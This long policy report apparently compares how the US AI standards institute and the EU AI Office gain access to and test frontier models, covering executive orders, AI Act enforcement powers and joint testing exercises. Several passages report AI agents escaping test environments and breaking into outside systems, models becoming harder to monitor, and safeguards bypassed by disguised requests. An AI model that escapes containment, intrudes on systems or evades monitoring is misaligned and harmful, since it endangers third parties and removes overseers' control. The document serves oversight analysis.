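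The institute cannot compel a developer to provide a model or act on its feedback, and it cannot block a release or fine anyone. Other parts of the government have stronger powers, and in June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to restrict access to Mythos and Fable. Chris Fall, then the head of CAISI, was reportedly briefed on the model's technical capabilities, and his staff seem to have tested the model days before Anthropic took it offline. But Transformer concluded that CAISI's evaluations had little influence on the decision, which resulted from a contest among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders.

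### The legal basis

The institute works under the general powers of NIST, its parent. NIST's statute allows it to study methods of measurement and make cooperative research arrangements with companies. The National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020 also directed NIST to support voluntary AI standards and develop a voluntary framework for managing AI risks. These laws give the institute a basis for running tests and signing agreements, but they do not require developers to take part.

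For a little over a year, the largest developers had to report to the government. President Biden imposed this duty in Executive Order 14110 of 30 October 2023, using the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president powers over industry for national defence. Companies training models with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the AI Act's threshold, had to report their training plans, how they protected the weights, and the results of their own red-team tests, but they did not have to hand over the model. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. The agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI remained in effect because they were based on the companies' consent.

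Lutnick's statement of June 2025 then gave the institute its present mandate. He made it industry's main point of contact in the federal government for testing commercial AI systems. He presented the change as a relief for companies, saying of the earlier rules, "Innovators will no longer be limited by these standards." The U.S. Department of Commerce also told CAISI to help secure American dominance of international AI standards and to guard American companies against burdensome foreign regulation.

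These instructions may make developers more willing to provide a model, since the officials who ask for it also have orders to defend the company's interests abroad. For the same reason, European officials may trust the results less. Lutnick issued the mandate without a vote in Congress, and he or a successor could replace it the same way.

### Executive Order 14409

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an order that created another voluntary way for the government to examine unreleased models. He was responding to models such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which in April had found thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities in major operating systems and web browsers. News reports and legal summaries describe the order differently, so the details below come from its text in the Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026).

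The order leaves agencies to define the "covered frontier models" it applies to. They must develop a classified process for measuring the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models and decide how capable a model must be to count as covered. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is still building meets this threshold. Developers can calculate for themselves whether a model meets the AI Act's public compute threshold, but they can't do the same for the US threshold because the test is classified.

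The order considers only cyber capabilities, so a model that could help somebody make a pathogen but was poor at hacking would fall outside it, although CAISI could still test the model under its own agreements. Federal News Network's *AI executive order sets stage for new cybersecurity directives* (2026) reported that David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, wrote that the order was meant only for models with "a meaningful step-change in cyber capabilities" and not for new version numbers of existing models. The order contains no exception for new versions, so whether they are covered depends on where officials set the threshold.

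The Treasury, the Department of War (the administration's name for the Defense Department) and Homeland Security lead the work, with the Department of War acting through the NSA and Homeland Security through its Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). They must consult the president's science adviser, the White House chief of staff through the National Cyber Director, and the Secretary of Commerce through the director of NIST. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a lobbying firm, notes that a May draft left the Commerce Secretary out of this consultation.

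The NSA director makes the final decision on which models are covered, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the science adviser, the head of CISA and officials from the Department of War. NIST is not on this list and the order does not mention CAISI, so the institute with the most experience of testing commercial models has no guaranteed part in the decision. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* lists NIST with the NSA and CISA as the builders of the classified test, but the order only requires that NIST be consulted about it.

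The order is somewhat unclear about how far the NSA director's authority extends. It says that "such a determination" belongs to the director, which could mean setting the threshold, judging a particular model, or both. In a letter, Republican senator Ted Budd reads the same passage as letting the director decide when to share assessments with developers and researchers (Office of Senator Budd, 2026).

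A developer in the scheme would give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before its planned release to "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The order sets no minimum period. The 30 days are counted back from the release to these partners, which may come well before the public release. For example, if a developer plans to give a group of banks access on 1 October and release the model to everyone in November, the government's access would begin on 1 September at the earliest. Federal News Network describes the rule as access 30 days before release to any other organisation, which makes the period sound fixed.

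The May draft had allowed up to 90 days, and BGR reports that some industry officials had pushed for 14. Sacks called the reduction a "game changer" because companies could fit 30 days of government testing into their other preparations without delaying a release. He said lawyers had told him these were calendar days, not working days. But the Congressional Research Service warns that the review may be too short to find the risks, and that the scheme will miss models if major developers decline to join or if officials define the covered models too narrowly.

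All three parts of the scheme are voluntary for developers: asking whether a model is covered, giving the government access, and working with officials to choose the trusted partners. The order requires suitable protection for confidential information and intellectual property. It also states that nothing in the relevant section authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for developing or releasing a model. Agencies keep the powers they have under other laws. The Commerce Department imposed its export restrictions on Anthropic in the same month.

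Some observers doubt that companies will feel free to refuse. TechTarget questions whether the scheme will be voluntary in practice for companies that hold or are bidding for federal contracts. Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* notes that the order gives no criteria for choosing trusted partners, although early access to a powerful model could be valuable to them. Juan Londoño, an analyst at the libertarian Cato Institute, said that this role could "open the door to potential weaponization" against companies in conflict with the administration. He had some reason for concern. The Defense Department had already labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which barred defence contractors from using its technology, and Anthropic had sued to overturn the label.

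The agencies had until 1 August to design the framework. Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*, reported that they had met the deadline but that the White House would not disclose the contents, who had seen them or when companies would begin to use the framework. Officials planned to discuss it with companies on 4 August (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*) but had still not published it by 10 September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). The institute has some role in it, according to CNA, and Transformer had heard in July that the role would be "crucial". Without the text, outsiders cannot tell whether the institute will run tests, advise the NSA or mainly deal with the companies.

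### Directors and the line to the White House

The institute had three leaders in about four months in 2026. In April the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he took charge. Transformer reported that people attributed this partly to the administration's hostility to Anthropic. Chris Fall, who had served in the Energy Department during Trump's first term, replaced him and resigned in July. Arvind Raman, a former dean of engineering at Purdue who had become director of NIST on 30 June, then became the institute's acting director while still running NIST.

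Accounts of Fall's departure differ. In Axios' *Scoop*, a Commerce official said that Fall's appointment had always been temporary and that Raman had been reviewing candidates for several weeks. In an August letter to Lutnick published by the House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats (2026), Representative Ro Khanna cited public reporting that the White House had forced out both Burns and Fall. The department had expected to name a permanent director within weeks of Fall's resignation. It had not done so as of 8 November, according to the Associated Press.

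Meanwhile, the White House was becoming more involved in running the institute. On 12 October, CNA carried a Reuters report, citing the news site The Information, that three senior officials of the institute, now called CAISSI, would move to the White House and report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. A senior Commerce official said that Lutnick had invited the two men about six months earlier to help manage the institute. A White House official attributed the move to problems coordinating with the Commerce Department.

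In November, two former government officials, speaking anonymously to protect current staff, told the Associated Press that the institute's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The institute remains part of the Commerce Department, so its staff may now receive instructions from both the department and the White House office. An informal arrangement also makes it harder for Congress or a developer to find out who approved a finding or ordered a change to it.

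Critics fear that the White House will politicise the institute's judgments on matters such as cybersecurity and biological weapons, and that officials could soften or suppress findings to please the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists told the Associated Press that she hoped to see "nonpartisan or bipartisan technocratic experts" in such institutions. The removal of Burns and the administration's decision in June to stop CAISI from publishing its assessments give these critics some support.

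Others expect the institute to gain influence and perhaps money from being closer to the president. The export restrictions in June support their case, since CAISI tested the model but had little influence on the outcome. Kratsios and Cairncross also help shape the process under Executive Order 14409, in which the institute has no guaranteed role. The argument is weaker on money, because Congress sets the budget and the White House can only ask for more.

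Much depends on what the new managers want from the institute. At a House hearing in January 2026, Kratsios supported making CAISI permanent by law but said it should focus on standards, as MeriTalk's *Obernolte Plans to Introduce Bill to Permanently Establish CAISI* reported. Representative Jay Obernolte, who was planning a bill to do this, put more emphasis on testing models, which he called essential for the agencies that regulate particular industries. Kratsios spoke before Mythos made advanced testing urgent for the administration, and he may have changed his mind since.

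The Super Intelligence Force, which Trump announced on 4 October, also has a say in AI policy. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it with the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Department of War's chief technology officer, and Scott Kupor, who heads the federal personnel office. They report to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. The group has no statutory authority (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*), so it cannot require companies to submit their models either.

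The group may still change how the government checks models. In a television interview described in MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*, Kupor said the group was considering how officials could verify companies' safety claims for themselves. He described options rather than a plan. Independent auditors might report to a company's board, while the government would still be able to check compliance and enforce existing laws. CAISSI could do some of that checking.

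### Bills in Congress

Congress has never formally authorised the institute, as FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* notes. Members of both parties want to authorise it, partly so that each new administration does not have to create its own agency.

Two Democratic and two Republican senators introduced the Future of AI Innovation Act on 26 February 2026. MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Senators Revive Bill to Codify Federal AI Standards Center* reports that the bill would write CAISI into law, require NIST to develop ways of attacking and defending AI systems in tests, and set up a coalition with American allies on AI standards. The bill would also have the Energy Department, the National Science Foundation and NIST run shared facilities for evaluating AI systems, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan Senate bill to establish AI standards,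 testbeds gets renewed*. A Senate committee approved an earlier version in 2024, but it did not become law.

The most ambitious proposal in the House is the Great American AI Act, which Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan released as a draft in June 2026. It would give the institute a permanent legal basis and require large developers to report critical safety incidents to the government. According to Transformer, one section would move the institute from NIST to elsewhere in the Commerce Department and have it license independent organisations to audit advanced models. Developers would need a licensed auditor but would not have to follow the auditor's recommendations. The draft would also override many state AI laws, and by July it had almost no chance of passing in the current Congress because most Democrats opposed that part.

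Obernolte's narrower bill, the AI Security and Innovation Act, has advanced further, winning the House science committee's approval in June. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that the bill would rename the institute again, to the Center for AI Security and Innovation, and limit how many "critical technical experts" it could hire. Obernolte proposed removing the limit but withdrew the amendment because he did not yet know the right number. The bill also calls for a study of whether the institute should leave NIST and whether it needs more authority. Some members have discussed moving it to the Energy, War or State departments, because the Commerce Department's main task of promoting economic growth could conflict with safety testing.

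This bill would protect the institute from a secretary who wanted to close it, and job security might help it recruit. But Transformer's account suggests that the institute would otherwise continue much as before. None of the three proposals, as reported, would let it demand an unreleased model or stop a release.

Other proposals would impose duties on developers. The Congressional Research Service lists a House bill, the Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act of 2025, that would require evaluation of certain models before deployment. In October 2026 Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate commerce committee, presented a framework for addressing "catastrophic" AI risks, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. Any bill that has not passed both chambers by the end of the current Congress in early January 2027 will lapse and need to be reintroduced.

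## How the AI Office gets a model to test

The AI Office can demand access to an advanced model that a company offers in the EU, whereas the US institute has to ask. But by early December 2026, the Commission had not announced any use of this power. Most of what the office knew about advanced models still came from tests that developers had run or commissioned, because the AI Act requires each provider to test its own model first.

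### The provider's own tests

Article 55 of the Act requires the provider of a general-purpose AI model with systemic risk to evaluate the model using standardised methods that reflect the state of the art. The provider must also carry out and document adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model do harm. The article does not specify which tests to run or what counts as a pass.

Under the Code of Practice, published in July 2025, a signatory must write a safety framework stating when it will test its models, which levels of risk it will accept and who is responsible, and give the AI Office an unredacted copy, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Before releasing a model, it must also send the office a report on the risks it found, the steps it took to reduce them and the work of any external evaluators. The office therefore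 receives a report on the unreleased model, but not the model itself.

After release, signatories must give enough independent evaluators free access to the most advanced versions of the model, including versions with minimal safeguards. The Code exempts models that are as safe as others already available. Signatories also promise not to take legal action against outsiders who test in good faith and disclose their findings responsibly. They must report serious incidents to regulators, within two days if the incident affects critical infrastructure.

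Signing the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is optional. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* states that most providers of the most advanced models have signed. They include OpenAI and Anthropic. Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

Signatories can point to the measures in the Code to show that they meet their duties under Article 55. A company that refuses to sign has the same duties but must show in some other way that it meets them. In a text reproduced in PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow*, the Commission promises signatories a lighter administrative burden and more legal certainty. It must take commitments under the Code into account when it sets a fine. But signing does not protect a company from enforcement,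 and OpenAI and Anthropic have both received formal questions.

Older models have more time. Providers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models released before 2 August 2025 into line with the Act.

### Requests for information

The AI Office prefers to start with informal talks. Between August 2025, when providers' duties took effect, and August 2026, when the Commission gained the power to enforce them, it held what it calls technical compliance dialogues with providers. It still regards these dialogues as its "first tool of choice" and may use its formal powers when they are not enough.

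The mildest of those powers is a request for information under Article 91. As Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains, the Commission can require a provider to produce its documentation and any further information needed to show that it complies. The request must state its legal basis and purpose, identify the information, set a deadline and warn of the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers.

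A request can only produce information that the provider has. If a provider never checked whether its model could switch off the software that monitors it, the provider would have no result to hand over. Its reply might reveal a breach of Article 55, but officials would still not know what the model could do until somebody tested it.

### The Commission's own evaluation

Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate a model itself in two cases. The office can evaluate any general-purpose model to check whether the provider is meeting its obligations, if the information gathered under Article 91 is insufficient. It can also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks at EU level, but only if the model is one with systemic risk. In both cases the office must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states, but it does not need the Board's agreement.

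An evaluation of systemic risk may begin with a warning from the scientific panel, a group of 60 independent experts. Under Article 90 of the EU AI Act, the panel can send the office a "qualified alert" if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the conditions for the systemic-risk category. The alert must describe the facts, give the panel's reasons and name a contact at the provider.

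A simple majority of the panel's members must support an alert, according to Springlex (2025), an unofficial copy of the Commission's rules for the panel. With all 60 seats filled, that means 31 votes. The requirement protects companies from an alert raised by one or two scientists, but it may slow the panel down when a risk is new and the evidence incomplete. An alert does not oblige the Commission to act, and the office does not have to wait for one, since Article 92 mentions alerts as a particular reason for an evaluation, not the only one.

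The Commission can use its own staff or appoint independent experts. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which took effect on 10 August, sets out the procedure. The Commission can choose experts through an open call, from a standing list, by public procurement or directly from the scientific panel. When judging an expert's independence, it must consider shared ownership, management, staff or resources, and any contracts with AI providers over at least the previous 12 months. The regulation does not say that such a contract always disqualifies an expert. A strict ban might exclude many of the people most experienced in testing advanced models, since developers are among the main customers for such tests.

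The regulation is most specific about access. The Commission may ask for several kinds, up to and including "all levels of access granted to employees of the provider", and each kind suits different tests:

- Through a programming interface, evaluators can send the model tasks and read its answers. This is enough to count how often it refuses dangerous requests.
- With the weights, they can retrain the model to stop refusing and then measure what it is able to do.
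- With access to the source code and the computers that run the model, they can check how the safeguards around it work.
- By inspecting and changing the state of the system during a conversation, they can study how it reaches an answer as well as the answer itself.

The AI Office's access to a model must be appropriate to the purpose of the evaluation. A test of how often the model refuses requests, for example, would hardly justify demanding its weights.

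The provider may not impose technical limits that seriously hinder the evaluation, and the Commission can set minimum standards for speed and capacity. These standards matter because evaluators often repeat each task many times. A test with 500 tasks and 20 attempts at each needs 10,000 runs, which would take 100 days if the provider allowed 100 runs a day and five days if it allowed 2,000.

The Commission can also require the provider to switch off any logging of what the evaluators do. Otherwise the provider could read their questions, learn what they suspect and perhaps train the model to do better on the same test.

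The provider has some protection during an evaluation. The request for access must state its legal basis, purpose, reasons and deadline, as well as the fines for refusing. Before making the request, the office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider about its internal tests and safeguards. Experts must keep business secrets confidential, and the provider can object that an expert is not independent or qualified. The Commission may dismiss the expert if the provider proves this "manifestly and unequivocally", which is a high standard.

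### Corrective measures and fines

Under the European Commission's *Article 93*, the Commission can ask a provider to take measures to reduce a systemic risk at EU level when an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about it. It can also ask a provider to restrict a model's availability, withdraw it from the market or recall it. A provider that does not comply can be fined.

In urgent cases, the 2026 regulation lets the Commission order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens formal proceedings. The Commission needs preliminary evidence of a breach and a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest covered by the Act.

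The European Commission's *Article 101* sets the maximum fine at 3 per cent of the provider's worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The fixed sum is higher for turnovers below €500 million, so a company with a turnover of €200 million could face a fine of €15 million, or 7.5 per cent of its turnover.

The Commission can impose a fine only if the provider acted intentionally or negligently. It must also find that the provider did at least one of the following:

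- broke the relevant rules of the Act
- ignored a request for information or answered it misleadingly
- failed to carry out a corrective measure
- refused access for an evaluation

A provider facing a fine has more rights than one undergoing an evaluation. The Commission must send it preliminary findings and give it at least 21 days to reply in writing. The provider can then see the documents mentioned in the findings, with other parties' secrets removed. Its outside lawyers and technical experts can usually read the Commission's entire file unredacted, except for internal papers, but they may not share its contents with the company.

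The Commission has five years from the breach to impose a fine, according to the German text of the regulation in the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. Each formal step, such as a request for information, restarts the five years, but the total normally cannot exceed ten. The provider can challenge the fine in the EU's Court of Justice, which may cancel, reduce or increase it.

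### From an alert to a fine

In an invented example, a company called Halden, with a worldwide turnover of €4 billion, offers an advanced model in the EU. Members of the scientific panel find signs that the model can break into the software hospitals use to run their networks. After 34 of the 60 members vote for an alert, the panel sends one to the AI Office.

The office informs the AI Board and asks Halden for its cybersecurity tests. Halden sends results from the public version of the model, which refused almost every request to attack a system. These results show that the safeguards work against simple requests, but reveal little about what the model could do without them. The office decides that the information is insufficient. It consults the Board and talks with Halden about its internal testing.

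The Commission then gives Halden 14 days to provide a version without safeguards, through an interface that can handle 2,000 runs a day and keeps no logs. Officials and two outside experts find that this version completes 45 of 100 attack tasks. They also find that a common way of disguising a request gets past the public version's safeguards in three attempts out of ten.

On these facts, Halden has not yet done anything that would justify a fine. A model can be dangerous even when its provider has followed the rules. The Commission asks Halden to strengthen the safeguards and restrict access to the model until it has done so. Halden refuses and leaves the model on the market unchanged.

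Halden has now failed to carry out a corrective measure. The Commission opens proceedings, sends its preliminary findings and considers Halden's reply. If it concludes that Halden acted intentionally or negligently, it can fine the company up to €120 million, or 3 per cent of €4 billion. The fine would probably be lower, because the Commission must weigh how serious the breach was and how long it lasted.

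### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026, just after OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests. Commission officials said on 31 July that both companies had told them about the incidents before going public, according to Reuters' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (2026).

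The Commission sent its first binding requests for information later that month. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reported on 26 August that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia had received requests about safety, security and how they trained their models. Mondaq dates the requests to 29 August and describes two sets. It reports that one set went to the 30 or more companies that had not published summaries of their training data or joined the informal talks. The other set, on safety and security, went to some of the most advanced developers, whose names and number the Commission did not publish. If Mondaq is right, far fewer than 30 companies may have had to answer questions about safety.

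In its safety questions, the Commission asked companies how much access they gave external evaluators and what they did about the evaluators' safety recommendations, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act enforcement starts with AI lab security requests*. It also asked how they protected models from theft, by people or by other AI systems, and how they monitored use after release. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, later said the companies had replied and the AI Office was analysing their answers.

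ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that Virkkunen told journalists in Lisbon the office had written again to OpenAI and Anthropic on 6 November. This time the Commission asked more specific questions: how many incidents had happened, which models were involved and which incidents affected Europe. According to a news report summarised by Uuk, it also asked how the companies had since changed their risk assessment and security, and about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor.

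Virkkunen said the companies had reported incidents as the Act requires, but that the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. This seems to conflict with the officials' statement of 31 July that the companies had informed them first, but both could be true. The officials were speaking about the incidents disclosed by then, while Virkkunen was speaking in November about several months of incidents at more than two companies. She added that the companies did not always know what their agents were doing.

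Some lawyers question whether the Act covers these incidents, since it generally exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* said that the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but that the Act would apply if a model escaped from its test environment and affected the EU market, as in the attack on Hugging Face. In Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*, people familiar with the matter made the slightly different argument that the escapes could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. No court has yet ruled on either argument.

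The outcome of this dispute affects when the AI Office can test a model. If the Act does not generally apply before release, the AI Office may need the developer's consent to test an unreleased model, as the US institute does, even though the AI Office has greater powers over models already on the market.

Bloomberg reports that the Commission was planning to open formal proceedings against both companies, possibly before the end of 2026, though the decision could slip to January. Punto Informatico calls the Commission's questions an investigation, but a Commission spokesperson told Bloomberg that it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. Taken literally, that means the Commission had not opened an Article 92 evaluation of either company's models. It had not announced one of any other company's models either.

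Formal proceedings could also make cooperation with Washington harder, because President Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies.

### Staff and testing capacity

Virkkunen told the European Parliament in a written reply that the AI Office had more than 140 staff, including more than 40 in its AI safety unit. Pisonero Hernández, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office work on*, reports that most of the unit's members had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. The safety unit alone is therefore larger than the technical staff that the US institute's $10 million budget could support.

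The Commission then expanded the office by 38 people to monitor AI companies as enforcement began, according to *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking*, an Associated Press report carried by KIRO 7. Monitoring also includes checking copyright policies and handling complaints, so not all of these people will test models.

The office may need many more staff. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain, which judged the office's planned staffing and budget inadequate. Pour Demain recommended having at least 160 people by 2030 to supervise general-purpose models alone, more than the 140 for the whole office in Virkkunen's reply.

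The office also draws on people outside the Commission. It has appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford professor who works on the safety and verification of AI systems, as its lead scientific adviser, and his tasks include supporting model testing. It has also invited companies and research groups to bid for contracts for technical help on AI safety. The Commission set aside one part of that tender for evaluating the safety and security of AI agents. Testing an agent takes more preparation than asking a model questions, because the evaluator has to build a realistic environment where the agent can use software without reaching real systems.

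The Commission is building its own secure test environments, according to a report by the German technology site Heise, summarised in etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). The Commission told Heise that it was in close contact with Anthropic and OpenAI about the environments, but would not discuss details or specific models. The environments would let the Commission test models without relying on a developer's computers. They will have to be very secure, because they could hold models without safeguards and because some of the incidents of summer 2026 began when agents escaped from test environments.

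### Whether legal power can replace expertise

With 40 safety staff, the AI Office cannot employ specialists in every weapon and every kind of cyberattack, but the Commission can hire outside experts and order a provider to give them the access they need. The threat of formal measures may also make companies more forthcoming in the informal talks, though it is hard for outsiders to judge how much, because the office does not publish what companies tell it.

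The Future Society, Pour Demain and other organisations argue in an open letter to EU leaders, summarised by Uuk, that the Act's strictest duties rest on providers' own declarations. They want the EU to develop ways to check claims about the computing power used in training and about evaluation results. For example, a company that underreported its computing power might avoid the systemic-risk category and the duty to evaluate its model under Article 55.

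A subtler objection in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’* (Martino Lena, 2026) is that providers make many judgments that look like technical details, and the Code lets them decide which to disclose and how. The paper cites OpenAI's safety document for GPT-6 Astra as one example. OpenAI counted the model's refusals in a capability test as successes, assuming that it could have done the tasks it refused.

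That choice can change a result considerably. Suppose a model completes 40 tasks out of 100, refuses 30 and fails at 30. It scores 70 per cent under OpenAI's rule, 40 per cent if refusals count as failures, and about 57 per cent (40 out of 70) if the evaluator leaves refusals out. OpenAI's rule is cautious, because it is more likely to overstate a danger than to miss one. But an official who compared a score under OpenAI's rule with another company's score under a different rule could easily rank the two models wrongly.

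Martino Lena proposes that the AI Office keep a public list of the points in a model's development where such judgments arise. Providers would have to say what they decided at each point, but could decide as they wished. The office could then compare companies and notice when one regularly made unusual choices. Officials would not learn from this whether a choice was right. Lena argues that better science alone cannot settle what counts as harmful or as a good evaluation.

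An Article 92 evaluation would partly answer both objections, because the office could set the tasks and the scoring rule itself and run the same test on several companies' models. The office would still need people who knew which tests to choose and could tell whether a model had failed because it lacked the ability or because the test was badly designed. Legal power is more useful for getting access to a model than for interpreting its behaviour, and it does little to reveal incidents that the companies have not noticed themselves.

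### External and embedded evaluators

The Commission is relying partly on independent evaluators to fill this gap. Virkkunen has said that the Act requires very capable models to be tested by outside experts. Article 55 itself requires providers to assess and reduce systemic risks, and the Code specifies how outside evaluators should contribute.

Outside tests may be unreliable, because a company could hire a weak evaluator or one that avoids embarrassing results in the hope of getting more work. The AI Office is therefore developing a system for scoring evaluators on their qualifications and independence. It presented a proposal to experts from 19 organisations at an online workshop on 15 July 2026. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, which introduces the workshop report published in October, says evaluators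 need knowledge of the risk in question and skill in running evaluations, and should be free from the provider's managerial, financial or operational influence.

Financial independence is difficult to define because a provider may pay for the test. The participants welcomed the proposal overall but suggested changes to the criteria for financial and managerial independence. The office describes the report as its current view, so the scores are not yet a licensing requirement for evaluators.

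The office is also considering embedded evaluations, in which independent evaluators work inside a developer for an extended period, with employee-like access to internal models, systems, staff and documents. They could examine models that the company uses internally but has not released, and read its incident records. An evaluator who tests a finished model for two weeks would probably miss much of this.

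On 27 November the office invited experts to a workshop on embedded evaluators in January 2027. The European Commission's *Call for participants* asks who should grade these evaluators, how long they should stay, what they should be allowed to publish and when a company could delay or redact their findings. It also asks about rotating evaluators and imposing cooling-off periods, which could reduce the risk that evaluators who spend months inside a company come to see its problems as the company does. The office has not yet proposed to make such evaluations compulsory, but some developers may accept them anyway. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has committed his company to embedded evaluators from outside.

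Hungary wants governments to go further, and in an informal paper in October it proposed a Frontier AI Safety Team (FAST) of EU experts who would join companies' work while a model was still being developed and tested. Calea Europeană's *UE are nevoie de un plan de intervenție în cazul incidentelor grave*, drawing on reporting by Politico, describes the team's members as independent evaluators vetted for security in advance. According to 444's *Tanács Zoltán* (2026), they would assess risks and could slow or stop the development of a model they judged too dangerous.

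Zoltán Tanács, Hungary's minister for science and technology, defended the plan before a meeting of EU ministers in Brussels on 1 December. He said Amodei had made similar proposals, but that voluntary commitments by companies were not enough. Finland and Estonia have separately called for Europe to be able to evaluate the most advanced models independently.

The Hungarian team would have a place inside the company before release and the power to stop development at that stage, both of which the AI Office largely lacks. It would probably need a new law or the companies' consent, because the AI Act generally does not regulate research and testing before a model reaches the market. Much of that development also takes place in the United States, where the team would have no authority unless the US government granted it.

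## What the joint testing exercises did and found

The testers in the Network's joint exercises used existing models, most of which anyone could download, so they did not need access to unreleased ones. The members published three joint exercises between November 2024 and July 2025. The US institute ran tests in the pilot, and the AI Office ran tests in the exercise on AI agents. According to the published record, the two have never tested the same model in the same exercise.

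### The founding of the Network

Gina Raimondo, then the US commerce secretary, launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024) traces the network to a statement of intent on AI safety science that governments signed there. Germany and Italy had signed the statement and were potential members, but in September Raimondo and Secretary of State Antony Blinken announced that Kenya would fill the last open place.

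The network's ten founding members first met in San Francisco in November 2024. They were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. The AI Office represents the EU, and France is also a member in its own right. The US institute was the first chair. In December 2025 the members renamed the network the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science and made the United Kingdom its coordinator, according to the UK Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

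The members agreed in their mission statement to work towards "a common technical understanding of AI safety risks and mitigations". The U.S. Department of Commerce listed four areas of work: research on AI safety, good practice in testing models, common approaches to tasks such as interpreting test results, and including more countries and sharing information with them. None of these areas obliges a member to accept another member's results or share its access to a model.

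The members also agreed that assessments of AI risk should have six qualities, including reproducibility, which means that a second team following the same description should get the same result. Before the San Francisco meeting, three members had tried to do this with a single model and found it harder than they expected.

### The pilot of November 2024

Teams from the American, British and Singaporean institutes ran the pilot in October and November 2024, with input from other members. They tested Llama 3.1 405B, a large model from Meta with public weights, and their technical experts met weekly to compare notes. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* describes the exercise as a proof of concept. The teams used public benchmarks and acknowledged that two were probably saturated, meaning leading models already scored too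 well for the results to reveal much. They accepted this because they wanted to learn about the process of joint testing.

One benchmark, GSM8K, consists of math word problems for schoolchildren. All three teams showed the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason in steps before answering. The American and Singaporean teams used the same eight. Another benchmark, SQuAD2.0, tests reading comprehension and includes questions that cannot be answered from the passage, to see whether the model invents an answer.

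| Institute | Mathematics, % correct | Reading, F1 score | Set-up for the reading test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 89.9, corrected to 96.2 | 77.5 | four examples, basic instructions, no step-by-step reasoning |
| United Kingdom | 94.8 ± 0.6 | 73.3 ± 0.4 | no examples, basic instructions, no step-by-step reasoning |
| United States | 96.4 ± 0.5 | 82.7 ± 0.3 | no examples, detailed instructions, step-by-step reasoning |

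Singapore's first mathematics score was 6.5 percentage points below the American one. Some difference between scores can come from chance, because any test uses only a sample of the possible questions. If a model answers a share *p* of such questions correctly and the test has *n* questions, the standard error of the score, the usual measure of this chance variation, is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*).

The teams did not publish *n*, the number of questions, but the British and American margins allow a rough estimate. If each margin is one standard error, then *n* is *p*(1 − *p*) divided by the square of the margin. The British figures give 0.948 × 0.052 / 0.006², or about 1,370, and the American figures give about 1,390. Because the teams rounded the margins, any *n* between about 1,200 and 1,600 would fit both.

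With 1,300 questions, the standard error is about 0.8 points for Singapore's first score and 0.5 points for the American score. The standard error of the difference is the square root of the sum of their squares, or about 1 point. The gap of 6.5 points is more than six times that, and chance would produce one this large less than once in a billion trials. If the published margins were instead 95 per cent intervals, which are about twice as wide as one standard error, the teams must have used nearly four times as many questions, and chance would be even less likely to explain the gap.

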